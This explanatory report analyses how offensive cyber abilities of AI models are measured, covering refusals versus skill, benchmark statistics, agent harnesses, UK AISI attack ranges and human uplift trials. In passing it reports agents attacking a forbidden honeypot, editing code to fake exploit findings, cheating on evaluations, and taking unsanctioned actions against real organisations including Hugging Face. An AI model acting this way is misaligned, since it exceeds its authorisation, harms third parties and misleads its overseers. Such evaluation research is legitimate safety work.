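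A model that refuses most requests can still attack unauthorised targets when it acts as an agent. OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym with a honeypot, a tempting service that the model isn't allowed to attack. Sol, which refused nearly every advanced request, exploited the forbidden service in 48.2% of tests when OpenAI ran it without production safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refused hardly anything, did so in about 5.5% of tests without special instructions, and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to agree to attack targets that the user owns without straying to ones that nobody authorised.

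### What "even when Astra does not refuse" adds

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". If this is right, the security training improved the model's skill as well as reducing its refusals.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a test has 100 tasks. Astra refuses 40 and solves 30 of the other 60. GPT-6 Cyber attempts all 100 and solves 36 of the 60 that Astra attempted, plus 20 of the 40 that Astra refused. GPT-6 Cyber scores 56% overall and Astra scores 30%, a gap of 26 points. Only six of those points come from tasks that both models attempted. The other 20 come from tasks that Astra refused, and the results don't show how many of those Astra could have solved.

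The fair comparison in this example is 36 against 30, on the same 60 tasks. Comparing Astra's success rate on its 60 tasks with GPT-6 Cyber's on all 100 would be misleading, because a model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous tasks, and those may also be the hardest.

OpenAI's claim has weaknesses besides coming from the seller. "Most" implies that Astra was at least as good on some tasks. The claim also doesn't include the size of the advantage, which could be one point or 20. A model can also accept a task but hold back, for example by stopping at a harmless crash when the user asked for a full exploit. A tester who looks only for outright refusals would mistake that for a lack of skill.

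A version that differs from the general model only in refusing less would solve most of these problems, and OpenAI has made one before. If the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber changed only the refusals, comparing it with GPT-5.5 would show the effect of fewer refusals, and comparing it with the full version would show the effect of the skill training. OpenAI's headline comparison in June was between the full version and GPT-5.5, so it combined the two effects.

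### Fable and Mythos

Comparing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos isolates willingness much better than comparing the models in OpenAI's pairs. In both the 5 and 5.2 versions, Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a difference between their scores on a security test isn't evidence that either is more skilled.

The difference could still be large, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the security requests that Fable 5.2's filters block. Suppose a tester ran Anthropic's Firefox exploit test on a Fable model set up this way, and the filters blocked every attempt. The tester would record Opus 4.8's success rate of about 9% for a model whose unfiltered counterpart, Mythos 5, scores 88%. Because this score is above zero, unlike Astra's when it refused, it could easily be mistaken for a real measurement of a weak model.

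OpenAI's table for the launch of Astra lists Fable 5 at 28.4% on ExploitGym and Fable 5.1 at 30.4%. Fable's filters are meant to block this kind of request, so the scores probably come from runs without them, which would in effect make them scores for Mythos. If so, Anthropic's model without its filters was roughly level with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which scored 32.1%. However, the companies may have used different harnesses, and the 1.7-point gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6-Cyber would be within chance even if they had used the same one.

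Testing Fable with its filters on shows what an ordinary customer can do, while testing Mythos shows what the weights can do, which matters if, for example, an attacker might steal them. Neither test can show what security training adds.

### Claims across companies

When OpenAI launched the full GPT-5.5-Cyber, it reported that the model had beaten Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, by 85.6% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's model was better. With 1,507 tasks, chance typically produces a difference of about 1.3 points, so a 1.8-point lead could be due to chance. The benchmark is also nearly saturated, and it only tests whether a model can crash a program, whereas the models now differ mainly in what they can do after the crash.

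Published CyberGym scores often come from different versions of the benchmark. Tech Jacks Solutions, which collected the scores, notes that Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on all 1,507 tasks, while the scores in the original paper come from a sample of 300. A score near 85% has a standard error of about two percentage points on 300 tasks and one on 1,507.

Google's scores are also hard to compare with those of other models. Google DeepMind (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on CyberGym inside CodeMender, its agent for finding and fixing flaws. CodeMender could call the model up to five times before submitting one final report. Google labels the result "pass@1", meaning that only one attempt at each task counts. That is accurate for the agent as a whole, but the model had more chances than one that works through each task once. Google took its competitors' scores from their own reports rather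 than running their models in CodeMender.

Google's comparison of two versions of its own model is more useful. On Chrome's V8 engine, 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues, the general 3.5 Flash found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36, according to Build Fast with AI. If the issues turned up independently, the difference between two such counts would typically vary by about

√(55 + 47) ≈ 10,

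so the Cyber version's lead of eight could be luck. Many of the issues probably overlap, which would make the lead somewhat more meaningful. The result points in the same direction as OpenAI's pairs, with a modest gain for the specialised version.

The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is available only to selected defenders, through Google's Fairwind Program. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claims "frontier-level performance" on CyberGym. That is impressive for a small, fast model, but several general models had already reached that level. Showing what the security training added would require a harder test and the ordinary 3.8 Flash's score on it. OpenAI's table for Astra doesn't provide such a score because it leaves the cybersecurity results for 3.8 Flash blank.

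### Cisco's Sec-ACE

Cisco's *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) avoids many of these problems by comparing models from different companies on the same tasks. It introduces an open benchmark of 1,294 tasks and a public ranking of 28 models. Cisco doesn't sell a competing frontier model, though it makes the small Foundation-Sec models. But Cisco isn't entirely neutral about GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI names Cisco's security team as one of the model's early users.

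The tasks cover four kinds of work. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, gives the numbers of tasks and the leading scores:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Leading model | Score |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 850 | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Exploiting running systems | 229 | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigating break-ins | 37 scenarios with 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
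| Fixing real vulnerabilities | 178 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

The security-trained model led both offensive categories, as expected from OpenAI's account. For each task, the model gets files or a running service, chooses its own tools and has to produce a hidden string or a defined effect. The running systems include 97 real vulnerabilities, including the Apache Struts flaw that led to the 2017 Equifax data breach. The models may have seen solutions to many of these tasks in training, because the vulnerabilities are public and the capture-the-flag tasks come from competitions held between 2023 and 2026.

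Ten of the 28 models have no offensive results, eight of them because their providers refused the tasks or don't serve them. Leaving the ten out is better than scoring them as zero, but it means that GPT-6 Cyber ranked first among only 18 models. The missing models hold seven of the eight best scores on investigating break-ins, so they include some of the strongest of the 28. One of them might have beaten GPT-6 Cyber if its provider had allowed the tasks.

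For the same reason, GPT-6 Cyber's first place doesn't show how much its security training helped. Measuring that would require running Astra on the same offensive tasks with its refusals removed. GPT-6 Luna's 63.4% on the capture-the-flag tasks gives some indication of how well a cheap model can do. Luna cost the least to run, averaging 6 cents per task compared with $3.84 for the most expensive model, and it beat the three most expensive models.

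No model led all four categories, and skill at attacking doesn't seem to guarantee skill at investigating. Even the best models answered only 64.3% of the questions about finding threats in Windows activity logs. An investigator has to reconstruct what someone else did from incomplete records and, unlike an attacker, usually can't check a guess by running it.

The patching scores are less certain than the offensive ones, because another language model judges whether each patch fixes the flaw. Cisco separately reports whether a known exploit still works on the patched program and whether the patch passes the project's own tests, where such checks exist. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents must find and repair flaws that nobody has pointed out to them, and a patch counts only if it blocks the exploit and the program still works as before. The benchmark has 100 public tasks and another 150 kept private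 for testing future models on flaws they haven't been trained on.

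## Tools, repeated attempts and computing budget

GPT-6 Cyber scored six to eight points higher than the general-purpose Astra on two tests. Changing only the software around a model can make a bigger difference. In tests by Dahiya and colleagues, Claude Code found nearly five times as many flaws when it was given security tools and a professional tester's method.

A harness makes a general-purpose model work more like a specialist by dividing the job into steps, supplying tools, keeping notes and checking the results.

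### Cloudflare's eight stages

In *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), Cloudflare says its security team first asked an ordinary coding agent, with no special harness, to find vulnerabilities in a repository (a project's collection of code). The agent reported some, but it covered too little of the code and produced few findings of value.

According to Cloudflare, a coding agent pursues one idea at a time, which suits building a feature but not a search for flaws that needs thousands of narrow checks. The model's context window also limits how much text it can work with at once. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what needs checking before the window fills up. The agent then compresses its notes and may lose flaws it found earlier.

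The team built a harness with eight stages and ran Mythos Preview inside it.

| Stage | What it does |
|---|---|
| Recon | Maps the code, notes where outsiders' data comes in and writes a list of tasks |
| Hunt | Runs about 50 agents at once, each looking for one kind of flaw in one area |
| Validate | Has a separate agent try to disprove each finding |
| Gapfill | Sends thinly covered areas back for another search |
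| Dedupe | Merges findings that have the same cause |
| Trace | Checks whether an outsider's data can reach the flaw |
| Feedback | Creates new tasks in other projects that use the faulty code |
| Report | Writes up the findings in a fixed format |

One hunting agent might check only whether captions in the photo viewer can overflow memory, while another checks how the viewer handles passwords. If a messaging app uses the viewer's code, the trace stage checks whether a stranger's photo can reach the part that copies captions. Cloudflare found that the model reasoned better when one agent decided whether the code was faulty and another decided whether an attacker could reach it.

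Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that the biggest jump in quality came from letting the hunting agents run and crash programs in a sandbox. The tool that agents used most was a wishlist for requesting things they lacked, such as a virtual machine. Once a person supplied the requested item, the harness ran the task again. The team also connected Semgrep, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, but the hunting agents never used it in a month of runs.

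Checking was essential because agents sometimes edited the source code to make their exploit work, then reported the flaw they had created. The harness now requires every proof to run on the original code. Of 20,799 candidates, about 12,057 passed this and other checks. Cloudflare combined them with findings from another harness and removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, which left 7,245 for its engineers.

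These figures show how much the harness filters out, but not how many flaws it misses, which Cloudflare acknowledges nobody can know. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from how the agents were arranged. Fifty agents use far more computing than one, and Cloudflare hasn't published a comparison that gives the single agent the same budget.

### Ten models on 200 tasks

In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) measured such effects separately using a factorial design, which varies several factors in combination. They tested ten models from seven providers on all 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, the university-level set that Zhuo and colleagues also used to test Cyber-Zero. Their harness extends D-CIPHER, in which a planner divides up the task and executors carry out the steps.

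| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Tools | Kali Linux, with over 100 security tools installed, raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points over Ubuntu, an ordinary version of Linux |
| Instructions | Automatically written prompts and tips for each type of task often lowered scores when the agent already had good tools |
| Agent arrangement | Using different models as planner and executor brought no meaningful benefit, and pairing a stronger model with a weaker one did worse than using one model for both |
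| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Pro, in second place, solved 52% |

A gain of 9.5 points is 19 tasks out of 200, more than the 14 tasks that separate the two best models. If the better tools help both models about equally, a tester who gave them only to Gemini would have ranked it first.

The tasks are public and, according to *CTFusion* (2026), come from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, so the models may have memorised some solutions. That could inflate the 59%. It matters less for the comparison between Kali and Ubuntu, because any memorised solutions would help a model in both environments.

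Merves and colleagues caution that their scores also reflect how well each model works with the harness. *Cyber Model Arena*, a 257-task benchmark from the security company Wiz, includes an extreme example. GPT-5.2 scored 12.2% in the OpenCode agent and 7.2% in Google's Gemini CLI. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the five categories, finding flaws in source code, where it scored 23.9% in OpenCode and 1.3% in Gemini CLI. On tasks about programming interfaces, it did slightly better in Gemini CLI. GPT-5.2 clearly had some skill at finding flaws in code, so the 1.3% probably reflects a problem with how the model and the agent worked together.

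### What 100 attempts can do

A harness can also run a model many times on the same target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 5% chance per attempt, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
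| 100 | 99% |

Readers need to know k, the number of attempts allowed per task, before they compare two scores. The original *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) paper gave models five attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 67% of tasks.

A 99% chance that at least one attempt works is useful to an attacker only if they can tell which one worked. Suppose a model makes 100 photos meant to take over a photo viewer, and five of them work. The attacker can open them all in their own copy of the viewer and keep one that works. Without a way to test the photos, they would have to pick one at random, with a 5% chance of success. Repeated attempts help much less with a task such as judging how serious a flaw is, because no program can pick out the right answer.

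The check also has to be sound. If Cloudflare's harness had accepted proofs that ran on edited code, more attempts would have produced more false successes.

### Why real attempts fall short of the formula

The formula is too optimistic if some targets are much harder than others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each attempt against one target in ten and no chance against the rest. Its average success rate for a single attempt is still 5%, but after 100 attempts at every target it will have broken into only 10% of them.

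Real results suggest that attempts are correlated in this way. In Cloudflare's early, simpler set-up, a single run found about half of the flaws that several runs found together, and these tended to be the simpler ones. Further runs helped, but each was less likely to find the subtle flaws. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw little variation between runs in their pilot experiments on vulnerable machines, which hints that models often get stuck in the same places.

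A harness can make the attempts more varied. Cloudflare switches between models because each one finds a different share of the flaws. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that replaces an unsuccessful agent with a new one and gives the new agent a record of what has already failed. After three agents fail, another model can act as a critic and suggest a different approach.

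Attackers also can't always practise on their own copy of the target. They can download a photo viewer, but to attack a company's private website they have to send every attempt to the company's computers. Cloudflare (2026) writes in *Defend against frontier cyber models* that models' attacks are often easier to notice than those of a careful human. A model can produce thousands of versions of an exploit, but many will share a recognisable pattern, so a filter rule that blocks one of these also blocks the others. But a model that has information about the filter can keep rewriting the attack until a version gets through. Cloudflare sells such filters, so it benefits if people think they work well.

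Even a modest risk of detection greatly reduces the value of repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker blocked for good, the chance of ever succeeding is

0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.34,

however many attempts the attacker is willing to make.

### A larger token budget

An attacker can also use more computing power on each attempt. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, studied this using time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that Lyptus used seven existing benchmarks and built a dataset of 291 tasks, and that ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the time estimates.

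To find the horizon, researchers fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. A simple version is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimates that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget increased the horizon about as much as ten months of model progress.

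The larger budget may not explain all of this gain. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so those tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens. If the two attempts were independent, a chance of about 29% on each would give a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. With b = 1, the model has a 29% chance of success on tasks about 2.4 times as long as its horizon, or 7.5 hours. A second attempt with the original 2 million tokens could therefore have produced more than half of the increase. The real effect is probably smaller because attempts are correlated, but measuring it would require rerunning the failures with the original budget.

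The 10.5-hour figure is also extrapolated from the curve, because the longest task in the seven benchmarks takes an expert 6.8 hours.

AISI also has evidence that larger budgets help. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their time horizons on its own short security tasks. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, even though the longest task takes a human 12 hours. But more computing doesn't help a model that is stuck, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on ExploitGym.

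Horizons also depend on the rest of the method. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes an earlier version of the study, which used single-shot evaluations and estimated a six-minute horizon for the best models of June 2025. Doubling every 5.7 months, that horizon would have been under 20 minutes by early 2026. Lyptus measured about three hours, so much of the difference probably comes from changes in the testing method.

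### Two open models in one harness

A harness may also let a cheap open model compete with expensive closed ones. In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security compared seven general-purpose models in its own four-agent system, which tries to exploit suspected flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that each model worked through the same 100 leads three times. The targets were web applications with realistic defences and 14 planted flaws each. They were newly built, so no model could have trained on them.

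| Model | Flaws found per run | Flaws found at least once in three runs | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 93% | below 100% | $0.81 |
| GLM 5.3 (open) | 86% | 100% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 86% | 93% | $9.54 |

The other four models, all closed, did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most expensive, at $31.85 per confirmed flaw.

The leading scores, from DeepSeek and Gemini, differ by only one flaw per application, since 93% of 14 flaws is 13 and 86% is 12. Scores this high also leave little room for a stronger model to do better. The harness supplied the leads, so the test provides little evidence of whether the models could have found the flaws themselves.

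Gemini's three runs are another sign that attempts are correlated. If it had missed flaws at random, only about 0.3% of them would have gone undetected in all three runs. It found 93% in total, leaving 7% undetected, which suggests that it kept missing the same ones.

The price difference is somewhat uncertain. A Security's costs cover only the four exploitation agents and exclude finding the leads, using a browser, writing reports and calls to an "advisor". The advisor's set-up varied between runs, so the harness wasn't completely fixed. The company calculated GLM's costs from official token prices but used recorded spending for the other models. It ran DeepSeek through one chosen provider after earlier runs with another had gone badly.

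A Security built both the benchmark and the harness, and a good result for cheap models suggests that much of the performance comes from its system rather than from an expensive model. The reported scores don't separate refusals from failures. Sol refuses most advanced security requests in OpenAI's test, so refusals may have lowered its score.

Other tests partly support the result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within one lab of the leader on the private websites in BB Arena, which also used a single harness. On longer attacks, open models seem to be further behind. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

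### How much credit the model deserves

If two models use the same harness and budget, the gap between their scores can reasonably be credited to the models, but each score also depends on the tools, the checks and the number of attempts. DeepSeek scored 93% in A Security's system but might find far fewer flaws when run in an ordinary coding agent.

A gap between two models in one harness may not hold in another. On the mathematics problems in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), GPT-5 had a time horizon of 0.56 hours without an agent and Grok 4 Fast had one of 0.32. With agents, Grok rose to 1.73 hours, overtaking GPT-5 at 1.44. Security rankings also differed between two studies. Claude Opus 4.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro in the study by Merves and colleagues, but in Rani and colleagues' harness, Gemini broke into 11 of 40 web services and Opus into seven. The two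 studies also used different tasks and the numbers are small, so the harness may not be the reason for the reversal.

A harness can favour the model it was built for. Cloudflare ran other leading models in its harness and found that they discovered many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview but tended to stop before chaining them. This fits the results on ExploitBench, where public models rarely got past the early steps. But Cloudflare had used Mythos Preview to adapt the harness to that model's strengths, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.

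Testing each model in at least two harnesses would show whether a ranking depends on the harness. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* says that GPT-5.2-Codex may only reach its best performance on long attacks with a different harness and other ways of drawing out its abilities. A company choosing a model for a harness it already has can rely on results from that harness, but someone estimating what attackers could do needs each model's best result across harnesses, since attackers can change theirs.

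## Multi-step attacks and people who use the models

Even with the best harness, a working exploit is usually only the start of a break-in. Suppose an employee opens a malicious photo in the photo viewer and the attacker's code starts running on her computer. The attacker wants the company's customer database, which is on a machine her computer can't contact directly.

### What an operation needs besides an exploit

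The attacker first finds out whose computer this is, what her account can do and which other machines it can reach. Then they choose a path. Her saved passwords might open a file server, or an old printer might have a published flaw, but either could be a dead end.

The attacker also has to recover from failure. If a password doesn't work, the employee may have changed it, or it may belong to another machine. An agent that misreads the failure can waste hours. Finally, the attacker has to stay focused on reaching the database, because breaking into everything else takes time and attracts attention.

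Irregular calls the combination of these skills "orchestration". Its *FrontierCyber* explains that a flaw alone may be useless to an attacker because the target company may not run the faulty code, the attacker may have no way to send data to that code, or the flaw may not lead to anything valuable.

Agents sometimes go beyond the goal they were given. AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in total, and found that some agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers the target relies on. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

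Such behaviour takes skill, but it would be a problem for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. It also complicates scoring, and AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### How a range keeps score

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI had moved beyond capture-the-flag tasks because they were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that a real intruder would face. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) tested models' knowledge of attacks with multiple-choice questions, over 90% of which DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly. They separately tested other models as agents in a simulated network.

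AISI's experts build a range by setting up a network and arranging its flaws so that an attack requires a series of steps. AISI then plots how many steps a model has completed against the number of tokens it has used.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines. The goal is to steal data from a protected database inside a company. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The 32 steps form nine milestones, which include stealing passwords, moving from one machine to another and analysing programs without their source code, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

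A model that completes 16 of the 32 steps isn't necessarily halfway to the database, because the next step may be harder than all the others combined.

A stalled run is also hard to interpret. AISI reports that GLM-5.2, the open model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. It may have lacked the security skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going, and the step count would be the same either way.

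### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished three of ten runs in April 2026 and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The three complete runs account for much of that difference. They contributed 32 steps each, so the other seven runs averaged about

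(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7 ≈ 18 steps.

When Mythos Preview failed, then, it got only slightly further than Opus did on average.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. It also covers Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology (the computers that control industrial equipment).

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
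|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 runs | Never completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | Never completed |

Ten runs each are too few to rank the models on The Last Ones. If the later Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, luck would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that Mythos Preview had improved, because no model had completed it before. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's office network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

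The Last Ones soon became too easy for newer models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it. Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, so the newer range is probably much harder.

### How fast the time horizon has grown

AISI also estimates time horizons from its shorter security tasks. Its main measure is the 80% horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under AISI's standard token limit.

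In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. The difference adds up quickly, because in a year the horizon would grow by a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

at the slower rate and

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether the results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks are too easy to show how large the jump was. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

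The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. But the February trend doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from software-engineering results published by METR, another evaluator. The similar rates are consistent with attack ability growing with general programming ability, but they don't prove it.

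### Networks that don't fight back

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. Neither network has defenders, and models are not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

Even a careful attacker would have trouble staying hidden for 32 steps. If each step had a 5% chance of alerting a security team, and the chances were independent, the attacker would complete all 32 unnoticed with probability

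0.95³² ≈ 0.19.

A model that carried out every step perfectly would still trigger an alert about four times in five. Whether the alert stopped the attack would depend on how quickly the team responded.

Zero Energy addresses part of this problem. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a network with separate Windows systems for the company's offices, its administrators and its research. Administrators use dedicated machines, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on each computer automatically blocks suspicious programs. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

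The models started without login details and had to recover a stored form of the research administrator's password. Mathur reports that, with no internet access, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so a security team would often have had most of a day to respond.

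How the models succeeded may matter more than how quickly they did. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This behaviour, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges, suggests that the models had become better at orienting themselves and recovering from setbacks, as well as at individual exploits.

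Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company in several ways. Nobody responded to alerts. AISI had to turn off a set of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, which may have helped the models recover the password. The software lacked the latest updates, and the misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network. AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and another inside it in the next version.

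In other respects, real companies are easier targets than Zero Energy, which had no careless employees or forgotten old machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who says the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help.

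Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most companies use. AISI has separately had models check its own cloud research platform for mistakes in the set-up. It reports that exploiting one of the mistakes took five steps, and that its engineers would have been unlikely to find the route in a routine review. This suggests that the skills carry over to cloud systems, which is encouraging for defenders who want to find such routes before attackers do.

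A few tests include opponents, such as the attack-and-defence contests in CAIBench and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). Shaikh and colleagues used a simulated network with five automated defenders, but the models they tested there were much weaker than Astra. Neither kind of test can show how a frontier model would do against experienced people who notice an intrusion and change their plans.

### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

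Irregular's tests, which it ran in cooperation with OpenAI, cover both real products and whole operations. FrontierCyber is the suite on which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular breaks the results down by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

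The predictions weren't very accurate, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. A gain within one class is therefore more meaningful than a comparison between classes. Astra's success rate at least doubled in every class except Elite.

Some successes required new discoveries. Astra found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system, which let it run its own code on the server. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attack would have needed another flaw. Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

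Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests models on operations with several stages. Its designers study real incidents, draw the attacker's possible choices as a tree, and build a new private network around it. Some routes lead nowhere. Simulated employees, some more suspicious than others, respond to attempts to deceive them, and monitoring tools react to what the attacker does. The benchmark also records how a model fails, for example by losing track of earlier findings or assuming access it doesn't have.

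Irregular's evaluation includes deception and a network that reacts, both of which AISI's ranges lack. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, and Sol in 27%. The environment is still simulated, and Irregular acknowledges that it can't fully reproduce human behaviour or real defences.

In Irregular's short network attack tasks, Sol succeeded in 94% of attempts and Astra in 100%. The models were much closer on these single steps than on whole scenarios, as one would expect if small errors accumulate over a long attack.

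Astra was far better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but not noticeably better at evasion, or avoiding detection. Sol succeeded in 51% of attempts at evasion tasks and Astra in 52%. The suite has only 22 tasks across three subjects, so this evidence is limited, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model that succeeds on an undefended range will also succeed on a defended one.

### What people gained from chatbots

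The ranges test models without a human partner. Uplift measures how much a model helps people:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

Meta ran an early uplift trial for its 2024 paper on Llama 3. The 62 volunteers, half of them security experts, attempted one hacking challenge with ordinary internet access and then a similar one with both internet access and Llama 3. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. But everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

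AISI later commissioned a larger trial from RAND, a research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned half of 157 participants to use AI models, which avoids the problem with order in Meta's study. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and participants used models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots.

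Participants attempted three attack chains, which covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with a technical background.

Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Suppose there were 40 novices in each group and about a third of them succeeded. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of

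√(2 × 0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points. An 18-point gain would be suggestive but could easily be luck.

The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" because the model seems to have given people basic skills or the motivation to continue.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. The figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would raise the average with AI and hide some of the benefit.

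Refusals also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the help people got from public models with safeguards on, and a more permissive model might have helped more.

### Claude Code on the same challenges

RAND's researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder ones.

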